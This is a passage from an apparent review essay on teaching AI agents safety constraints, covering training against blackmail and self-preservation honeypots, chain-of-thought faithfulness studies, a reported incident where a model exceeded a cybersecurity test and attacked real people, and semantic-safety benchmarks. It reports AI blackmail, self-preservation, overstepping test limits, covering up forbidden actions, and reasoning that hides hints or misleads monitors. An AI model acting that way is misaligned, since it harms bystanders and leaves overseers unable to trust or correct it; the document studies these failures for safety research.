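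They then gave the model extra instructions while generating the transcripts, for example to oppose deception, work within established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The agent again declined in every transcript, but now it usually discussed its ethical obligations instead of getting on with its work. In one case, it noted that altering performance data would be falsifying records and planned to object openly to a measure it considered unfair. Training on the best set of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

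| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Agent declines and discusses the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of transfer. In this data, the user faces the dilemma. They might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight, and the model only recommends what to do and explains why. Nobody threatens to replace the model, and it has no tools. Yet 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test.

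The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit of misbehaviour. This matters because training on copies of a test can improve the score without improving much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

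### What the rewriting step did

Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. A model generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's request.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the request.
5. Claude wrote a first answer, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

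They then left out one step at a time to see which mattered. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases without step 6 and in 2% without step 4, which is within the margin of error.

The unrevised answers were almost useless, even though they covered the same dilemmas and came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The result therefore depended on the quality of the answers, since exposure to ethical problems can't explain it.

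It's less clear which quality of the training answers makes the difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. But rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can change the recommendation as well as the explanation, and can make the answer more careful in other ways. The extra instructions in the honeypot experiment added particular values, such as deference to people, as well as ethical discussion. To isolate the effect of reasons, someone would have to keep the rewritten recommendations, delete the explanations and train a second model on what was left.

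More varied training situations also seem to help, even without better explanations. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on harmful requests. In some versions, they added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and varied the background instructions more, but left the requests unchanged. Performance on the honeypots then improved slightly but significantly faster. The score was still only a number, and the improvement came from attaching it to a wider range of situations, which is the expected remedy when an agent's samples lack information.

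### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Demonstrations often don't settle why a choice was made. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to supply the reason by training a model, before it sees demonstrations, on generated documents such as memos, blog posts and case studies that discuss its model spec from many angles. This is a form of synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the training texts resemble pretraining data.

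In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations are chats in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone who likes affordable things might have these preferences, and so might someone who likes American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about each spec. They then trained both copies on the same chats.

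The copies ended up with different values. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats also helped instill them.

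According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, the training documents had to explain the cheese preferences as a consequence of the value; including both in the same training data wasn't enough. This is the closest experimental counterpart to the vase and the pillar. An explanation can settle which of several rules the designer meant, at least for a model that can read it.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a safety problem. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, with no tools or long series of emails. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions for two open-weight models.

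| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so it doesn't test OpenAI's full method. Neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result.

The tests behind these figures differed from training more in setting than in subject. The spec discussed self-preservation directly, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement and using Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. A model trained on this material and then faced with replacement meets a kind of hazard that its training covered, though in a new setting. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* was further from its test, because in that data the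 model only helped other people with their dilemmas.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a spec. They wrote three versions with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower subrules and was as long as the second. They trained the models on equal amounts of data for each version.

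Both longer versions led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. This supports Anthropic's view that reasons help a model in situations the rules don't mention, but it also supports people who would rather make the rules more complete. A designer who distrusts broad values can get part of the benefit by writing more detailed rules.

Reasons had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. The Decoder gives the example of a model that describes its own deletion as an irreversible action of the kind a rule was supposed to prevent. In this experiment, reasons made such arguments less common, although critics might expect reasons to encourage them, as with the robot that found a replacement vase.

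| Version of the spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is probably because a rule against irreversible actions is easy to stretch if nothing indicates whom it protects. But the explanations in this spec were also written to discourage self-preservation, and the test gave models a motive to preserve themselves. Explanations that addressed that motive less directly might offer less protection.

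### How far these results reach

The tests are narrow. Kutasov and colleagues used three honeypots and a broader but still limited audit. They don't treat a rate of zero on these tests as a guarantee of safety. Li and colleagues studied one form of misbehaviour.

The advantage of documents may also shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and increased the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times less demonstration data to do equally well. But on Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually caught up, and both methods' scores approached zero. A developer with plenty of good demonstrations may therefore gain little from documents, though this test can't show whether they would still help on harder problems, because no method can score below zero.

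Most of the training in both studies was supervised, so the models learned to imitate written text. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model, because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. The Decoder reports that Li and colleagues had not tested their method under that pressure. Kutasov and colleagues say they got similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, if the training environments encourage it.

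OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They first trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, while the third received neither set. They then used reinforcement learning to teach all three to reason, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good AIs scored best and the copy trained on bad AIs scored worst. On most of the chat tests, those two copies scored about the same. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the averages for all three were indistinguishable.

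OpenAI's result shows that a clear effect near the training data can disappear in the situations that matter most. It doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose documents explained a particular spec and were followed by demonstrations of that spec. OpenAI's documents were about fictional AIs, and no matching demonstrations followed.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents had set out to fix these same faults, so the results mostly test new instances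 of these faults.

Experience with deployed models has been less encouraging. Anthropic applied the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, for the company's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He added that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The successful experiments show that training can carry over to an unfamiliar setting, but they don't give developers a reliable way to predict where it will.

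### An experiment that would compare the four channels

None of these studies gives the same agent the same constraint as a cost, a formula, demonstrations and a sentence, then tests each version on the same unseen hazards. Their results can't be compared directly either, because Zhang and colleagues measured total cost in SafeVLA, Tabbara and colleagues counted collisions, and Li and colleagues counted harmful actions by an email agent.

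A direct comparison could take place in a simulated house where a robot fetches cups. The training rooms would contain glass vases and china plates, and every version of the robot would start from the same pretrained network and practise the same errands. The versions would differ only in the safety information:

- One robot receives a cost of 1 for each breakage.
- One has a monitor for the formula "always, not broken(vase) and not broken(plate)", and a filter that enforces it.
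- One learns from recordings of a careful person on the same errands.
- One reads "Don't touch the vases or the plates", and another reads the same sentence followed by "They break easily and the owner can't replace them."
- One receives no safety information, because a pretrained robot may already avoid some hazards.

These constraints are all narrow, but a skilled designer might write a broader cost, as Zhang and colleagues did, or a formula that lists what is allowed. The experiment should therefore also recruit several designers for each channel, give them equal time and show them only the training rooms. Otherwise, differences between individual designers could be mistaken for differences between channels.

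Each robot would then face all four kinds of change. For a new layout, the researchers would rearrange the rooms. For a new wording, they would paraphrase the sentence, substitute an equivalent formula, use recordings of a different person, or set the cost to 2 instead of 1, depending on the channel. For new instances, they would add an aquarium and a light bulb. For new kinds of hazard, they would add a sleeping cat and a wet floor beside an electrical socket.

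Every test room would also need harmless objects, such as a cushion and a steel pan. The main measure would be the difference between how often the robot touches the harmless objects and how often it runs into the hazards, as in Tabbara and colleagues' test with two objects. The researchers would also measure the share of errands it completes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 52% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 600 runs for each condition.

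Another robot should receive the same costs but interpret them using inverse reward design. If it avoids both the cushion and the aquarium, it is only being cautious about everything unfamiliar, as in Lavaland. If it avoids only the aquarium, its pretrained concepts probably helped it work out that the training hazards were fragile.

The two robots given sentences would provide the cleanest test of whether reasons matter, since both know which objects to avoid but only one has been told why. If the robot given the reason avoids the aquarium and still moves the cushion, while the other treats both objects alike, the explanation caused the difference. The wet socket is a harder case because it isn't fragile and none of the narrow constraints mentions electricity. A robot that avoids it only when given safety information about vases must have inferred a wider concern for the house. If the robot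 with no safety information also avoids it, the caution came from pretraining.

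## Can the agent say why an action is unsafe, and can the answer be trusted

An experiment on cups and vases would measure what each robot avoids. The owner might also ask the robot about a single decision, such as why it did not take the short route. A true answer would help her predict what the robot will do near an aquarium.

When asked why a short route is unsafe, a robot trained on costs can give the output of its cost critic, the network that predicts future costs, such as 0.1 for the short route and 0 for the long one. The owner learns that the short route has a higher predicted cost, and by how much, but not what the harm would be. The 0.1 could mean a one-in-ten chance of breaking a vase, if the designer scored that at 1, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of something scored at 100.

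### Splitting the number into parts

Keeping the hazards separate removes some of this ambiguity. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave an agent one reward for each type of outcome. The agent learns a value Q_c for each type c, which is the total reward of that type it expects after taking action a in state s. It still chooses the action with the highest sum:

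$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose breaking a vase has a cost of 40 and hitting the cat has a cost of 100. On the short route, the robot has a 10% chance of breaking the vase and a 1% chance of hitting the cat. The long route earns less reward, and the robot tends to scrape a wall there.

| Type | Short route | Long route | Difference in favour of the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 7 | −3 |
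| Vase | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Cat | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wall | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |

The last column gives the answer to the owner's question for each type. For agents with many types, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter answer, the minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 3.5 and the vase alone counts for 4, so the robot can leave the cat out of its explanation.

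The parts mislead people unless they all describe the same future behaviour. An earlier algorithm let each part assume that the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that part. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its value for gold assumed that it would go back for the gold, its value for treasure assumed that it would also open the chest, and it did neither. The remedy was to make every part assume the same next action, the one with the highest total:

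$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s', a')$$

Here r_c is the reward of type c, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part then converges to its correct value in worlds small enough to list in a table. The older error would be dangerous for safety costs, because the vase part could be calculated as if the robot will swerve towards the cat, and the cat part as if it will swerve towards the vase, so both would look safe.

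Even an accurate breakdown of the reward may not be enough for a lay reader to understand an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. People who had both bars showing the reward types and maps of what the agent was attending to did significantly better than those who had neither. Neither the bars nor the maps produced a significant improvement alone.

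Later methods fill in other details. The bars don't show when the agent expects each reward, so *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the value by future time step. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads a single "unsafe" label from the end of a run over its steps, so that in a driving simulation the actions leading up to a violation receive higher costs. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of a reward function and rewrites it as named parts, which recovers information that the designer had written down but the agent had never received.

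None of these methods explains why the vase matters. The vase column has a size and a label, but only people use the label, so the agent would behave identically if the programmer had called the column "cost 2". An aquarium would have no column unless someone had added one.

### Clauses, regions and sentences

A monitor, the small state machine that checks a run against a formula, can give a more definite answer. For the path grass, lava, grass, water, it identifies the broken rule (no lava before water) and the step that broke it (the second). With a shield, the explanation can come before anything goes wrong. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a shield's decisions as small decision trees that show, in turn, why a state is risky, why an action is unsafe and what could follow from it. In one example, braking is the only safe action because the obstacle is less than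 5 metres away.

These answers are exact about the shield, because its rules determine what it blocks, but they may not explain the robot's behavior. If the robot's own policy chose the long route, the shield had nothing to block, and the choice came from a network that the formula doesn't describe. The formula also doesn't give the reason for the rule.

A robot that has learned a constraint from demonstrations can tell its owner which region it is avoiding. In the room with cells A, B and C, a robot using Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would answer that it was avoiding A, which is bare floor. The owner could see that the answer is odd, but it wouldn't help her find the vase in B or the cat in C.

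A robot with a language model could answer, "The vase is fragile and the owner can't replace it." This is the only answer so far that also applies to the aquarium. But it is the easiest to produce when the reason played no part in the robot's choice, because the human writing used to train the model contains many good reasons for not breaking things.

### Correct, faithful and binding explanations

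An agent's explanation of why an action is unsafe can be good in three ways. It is correct if it gives the real reason the action is unsafe, faithful if it reports what drove the agent's choice, and binding if it governs the agent's later choices.

Suppose the robot has learned to avoid shiny objects, but when someone asks about the vase, it recites the sentence about fragility from its instructions. That explanation is correct but not faithful. The owner would probably prefer the faithful answer, "I avoid shiny things", even though it gives the wrong reason for avoiding the vase, because she could see the robot's mistake. An unfaithful explanation can also become binding later, if the robot invents a reason after acting, stores it in its notes and consults them on the next trip.

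Each property needs its own test. Checking correctness requires comparing the answer with what the designer wanted. To check faithfulness, one can replace the glass vase with a shiny steel one. If the robot still makes the detour, fragility wasn't the cause. To check whether the explanation is binding, one can put an aquarium on the route and see whether the robot avoids that too.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes an automatic version of such tests and proposes training models to pass them. The tester changes the factors in the prompt that the model called decisive in its reasoning, then checks whether the model's behaviour before and after the change matches that reasoning. Such training could produce explanations that govern behaviour more reliably, but a robot that always avoided shiny things and gave shininess as its reason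 would also pass.

### Planted hints

Most of the evidence on language models concerns faithfulness. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers hope to monitor it for signs of trouble. To test whether the chain of thought is complete, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. When Anthropic researchers tried this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, the models acknowledged some kinds of hint in as few as 25% of cases.

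*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of misleading hint. For the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the paper searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
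| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two thirds of cases. When a professor had supposedly endorsed the wrong answer, models mentioned this in both their reasoning and their answer 58.8% of the time. But when the hint came from leaked or stolen information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning 62.7% of the time. The share of reasoning-only cases also varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

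A keyword search is imprecise because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Young notes that in a companion study, the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The figures are therefore better evidence of the difference between reasoning and answers than of how often reasoning is faithful.

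In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either in the user's message or returned by a tool, as an email or browsing history might be. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. They counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence, then checked whether its reasoning stated that it had decided to tailor its answer.

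The main measure combines two rates:

$$\text{unrecorded} = \text{followed} \times (1 - \text{recorded})$$

Roughly half of the answers followed the user's preference. If the reasoning recorded that decision in 40% of those, about 30% of all answers would follow the preference without a record. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool or had to be inferred than when it was in the user's message. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in unrecorded answers by at most 7 points.

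This matters for safety because agents often find constraints in files and emails rather than in direct instructions. A household robot might change its route after reading a note on the fridge and never mention the note in its reasoning. But Gema and colleagues used political and ethical preferences, not hazards, and they measured whether a model reported its decision, not whether the reasoning caused it.

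Testing whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer requires an intervention. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows, and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may not affect the answer, whereas a hard problem may require it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns against judging the role of reasoning by reading it. It compares the steps that look important with those that are, and cites evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If difficulty matters in the same way for safety, written reasoning should be more informative about a long, complicated plan than about a swerve around a vase.

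### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm. In the most serious run, the model had described its target, the maintainer of a software project, as simulated.

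If that belief had caused the behaviour, correcting it should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulator with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its own work just before the harmful step and added facts indicating that the maintainer was real and outside the test. They either let the model continue from this edited summary or gave it the same summary and asked it about the situation.

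After about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the act would be harmful and out of bounds. After 16, it still went ahead in every observed run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

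The model therefore answered the direct question correctly but did not act on its answer. It also said that the target was simulated, but this probably wasn't the whole cause, since the behaviour continued after the model stopped saying so. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

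They also examined why models held back in 100 further simulated scenarios. Most of the models that stopped reasoned mainly that the act was harmful or outside their task, but Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. While a door is locked, a robot that leaves the vase alone only because it can't get in behaves the same as one that is trying not to break it, so its behavior doesn't show what it would do if the door were open.

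Newer Anthropic models misbehaved much less in these scenarios, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic investigated similar incidents of its own and could not find a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though it found that such reasoning had decreased across its production models over time.

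### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Training a model on its developer's values can also produce two sets of answers. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, then asked some questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The gap remained when the training also included good examples of an assistant answering in line with the constitution, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model has not fully attached itself to the character called Claude.

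A model's answer about Claude may be an accurate account of a document, much as a new employee can recite company policy without having adopted it. Asking about "you" may not reveal anything deeper, and in other experiments models endorse a belief when asked but generalise against it. However, the experimental models that scored better on open-ended questions about the constitution also did better on the blackmail test. This correlation shows that the two improved together under the training, but not that either kind of answer caused a particular choice.

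### Representations of harm

If a model's words are unreliable, researchers can look at its internal activity instead. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from that activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes matched a language model that had read the full reasoning at predicting whether the reasoning model would use a planted hint. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the language model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity behind each word of the reasoning into readable concepts, then trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning stops being faithful.

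Research on harm itself has mostly studied refusals. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single direction, a pattern of internal activity that varies in strength. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern led a model to classify a harmless request as harmful, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to produce a refusal without changing how the model classified the request. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, which is at least consistent with what the UK researchers saw.

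A pattern shared by many refusals may be evidence that a model represents harm in general, but it can't be used to tell one reason for refusing from another. To show that the robot avoids the vase because the vase is fragile, researchers would have to find separate representations of "fragile" and "hot", then show that suppressing the first changes how the robot behaves around glass but not around a stove.

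The reasons models state may not distinguish much between outputs either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers wrote part of a model's output for it and then asked whether it had meant to produce those words. In 6,767 cases the model said it had not. Llama models most often cited a breach of policy (51.1%), Qwen models a lack of intent (53.6%) and Gemma models a failure of their safety protocols (53.1%). Such large differences between families suggest that the stated reason partly reflects a habit of phrasing rather than what the output contained.

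### What people can do with an imperfect reason

People who favour written constraints can accept all this and still prefer a sentence to a number, because they can see from a sentence what to correct. For instance, someone who reads the rule Gallego's agent wrote about the box can see that it is too narrow and rewrite it. If a cost critic outputs 0.1 where it should output 0.5, the reader can see at most that the number is wrong.

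The robot planner keeps its rules in a written library. When its Safety Inspector rejects a plan, the planner makes a new one from the corrected list of rules, and the robot never carries out the Inspector's own suggested plan. Wu and colleagues also have a reviewing model check each correction before the system learns from it. Every change to the library is a sentence that an engineer can read and delete.

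An honest account of a bad decision can also show what training needs to correct. Before the extra training, models that chose blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' tests often acknowledged that the act could count as blackmail, then put their assigned goal first. If that account was accurate, these models already knew what blackmail is but still needed to learn that a goal doesn't justify it.

Labelled numbers offer some of the same help as sentences. Juozapaitis and colleagues found out why their agent kept walking into a wall by looking at its separate value for gold, which could not be seen in the total. Numbers and sentences therefore differ partly in degree, and designers who prefer costs could narrow the gap by splitting them into more labelled parts.

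The UK researchers' experience partly supports the defenders. Järviniemi and colleagues could not verify that the models' reasoning was faithful, but they describe it as crucial to understanding the incident. They also warn that it can mislead a monitor. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A stated reason is therefore more useful for investigating a decision than for deciding whether to allow it. If the agent says the vase is fragile, for example, its owner can easily test that reason by substituting a steel vase.

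## Whether pretraining should supply the safety concepts

Swapping a glass vase for a steel one can show whether fragility affects a robot's route, but a robot can pass this test only if it has some concept of fragility. An untrained network starts without one, while a robot built on a pretrained model starts with many concepts, associations and expectations learned from human writing and pictures. This knowledge, which the model has before any safety training, is called the pretrained prior.

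The main argument for taking safety concepts from pretraining is that nobody can list every hazard, because many hazards are combinations of ordinary things. A bread knife on a low table is usually harmless, and so is a toddler in a kitchen, but a robot should keep the two apart. A house with 200 kinds of object contains 19,900 possible pairs of kinds and over 1.3 million possible groups of three. No designer will write a cost for each, but a model trained on text about kitchens, burns and small children already connects knives, heat and toddlers.

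Critics point out that nobody vetted most of the pretraining text from which a model learns its safety concepts. An engineer can read a cost function or a formula, but not the associations inside a network with billions of parameters. A model can also have the right concept without acting on it, as when Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and carried it out anyway.

Avoiding pretraining doesn't remove hidden assumptions, though. An untrained network also has biases, and they help determine what a robot learns from costs for touching a vase and a pillar. These biases are no easier to inspect than those learned from text. The designer is therefore choosing between priors, and the case for the pretrained one depends on how well it performs when an agent relies on it.

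### Recognising danger in an image

Tetteh and Fleming added pretrained concepts to their driving agent's training by giving CLIP, the image-matching model, some sentences describing good driving and others describing danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent received neither the images nor the sentences. It trained with PPO-Lagrangian on the ordinary collision cost, but it also received a small bonus when the scene matched the good-driving sentences, and the average match with the danger sentences fed into the Lagrange multiplier.

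The table shows the share of test episodes that ended in what Tetteh and Fleming call a catastrophe, a total cost above four times the budget.

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 points |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 points |

CLIP made the agent safer in the hardest setting, which had the densest traffic and the largest map, but more dangerous in the easiest. Tetteh and Fleming could not explain the increase in danger. The improvement in the hardest setting is also hard to interpret. The agent trained with CLIP may have been safer partly because it drove less. In 28.6% of the hard episodes it incurred no cost but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the other agent. When the researchers retrained the same set-up with four of the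 same random seeds, the catastrophe rate differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the improvement.

If CLIP could recognise an approaching crash, its danger score should rise just before one. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on a separate racing benchmark by comparing scores from moments up to 40 steps before a collision against scores from other moments. They calculated the probability that a moment before a collision scores higher than another moment, so guessing would give 0.5. For the danger sentences, the values ranged from about 0.20 to 0.46, so the match was, if anything, weaker before a crash. No other CLIP score rose either. They didn't run this check in the three settings in the table, so they can't rule out some advance warning there.

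The multiplier could not have passed on a warning in any case. The algorithm averages the danger score over a training round of 20,000 steps, which erases its timing, so even a perfect crash detector would have been no use. Once training settles, the score can only shift the cost budget:

$$J_C = d + \eta\,(\tau - \bar c)$$

Here d is the original budget, c̄ is the average danger score, τ is a reference level of 0.5 and η is a weight of 0.01. The average score on the racing benchmark was 0.624, so a budget of 25 fell by about 0.001. CLIP may well have some concept of a crash, but through this channel it barely changed the budget.

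CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models can answer questions about an image. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these newer models as judges of a robot's rule violations. The results varied widely, and five models caught fewer than one violation in ten.

| Model | Violations recognised | Safe images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
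| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% |

Half the test images showed violations, but violations would be rare in normal use. If 50 of every 1,000 images from a working robot showed one, then at the rates in the table the Gemini model would catch about 28 of them and raise about 46 false alarms. Most of its alarms would therefore be wrong.

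Some of these errors may come from missing information rather than missing concepts. Tabbara and colleagues counted any disturbance of a forbidden object as a violation, even a slight shift, but the models judged a single moment. A picture of a box on a table may not show that the box has moved.

### Recognising what makes a situation dangerous

A robot that never bumps into anything can still do harm, for example by storing bleach in a drinks bottle. Researchers call this problem semantic safety, because the danger depends on what things are and who might use them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for it called ASIMOV, using real scenes and hospital injury reports. It covers 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They report a top alignment rate of 84.3%.

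They also developed a program that writes rules for robots from the same kind of data. This partly answers the objection that nobody can inspect a pretrained prior. A model can draft a rule using pretrained information about bleach and bottles, and an engineer can then read, correct or delete it before any robot uses it. The engineer still can't see which rules the model has missed.

Google's models for robots have improved on such tests. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, from April 2026, outperformed the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% with text and 10% with video on tasks modelled on injury reports, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that its successor, released in July, outperformed ER 1.6 and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The new model can stop a humanoid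 robot when someone approaches and have it resume work once the area is clear.

A newer version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests decisions as well as recognition. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These abilities matter because a model could recognise that bleach in a drinks bottle is dangerous and still follow an instruction to put it there.

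ER 1.6 was also the best of the eleven judges in Tabbara and colleagues' test, so ER 2 might catch more violations there too. But *SafeCasa* (2026), a November benchmark that scores a robot's safety separately from its task success, still found it challenging to detect physical danger reliably, even after training vision-language models on its own examples.

### What a model expects an AI to do

Training text describes AI systems as well as knives and toddlers, and many of the AI systems in science fiction behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues think this helps explain why Claude 4 models chose blackmail in their tests. They argue that where safety training is limited, a model falls back on its pretrained prior, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might.

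They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills. If either explanation were right, more of the same training should have increased misbehaviour. Instead, misbehaviour fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of their new data.

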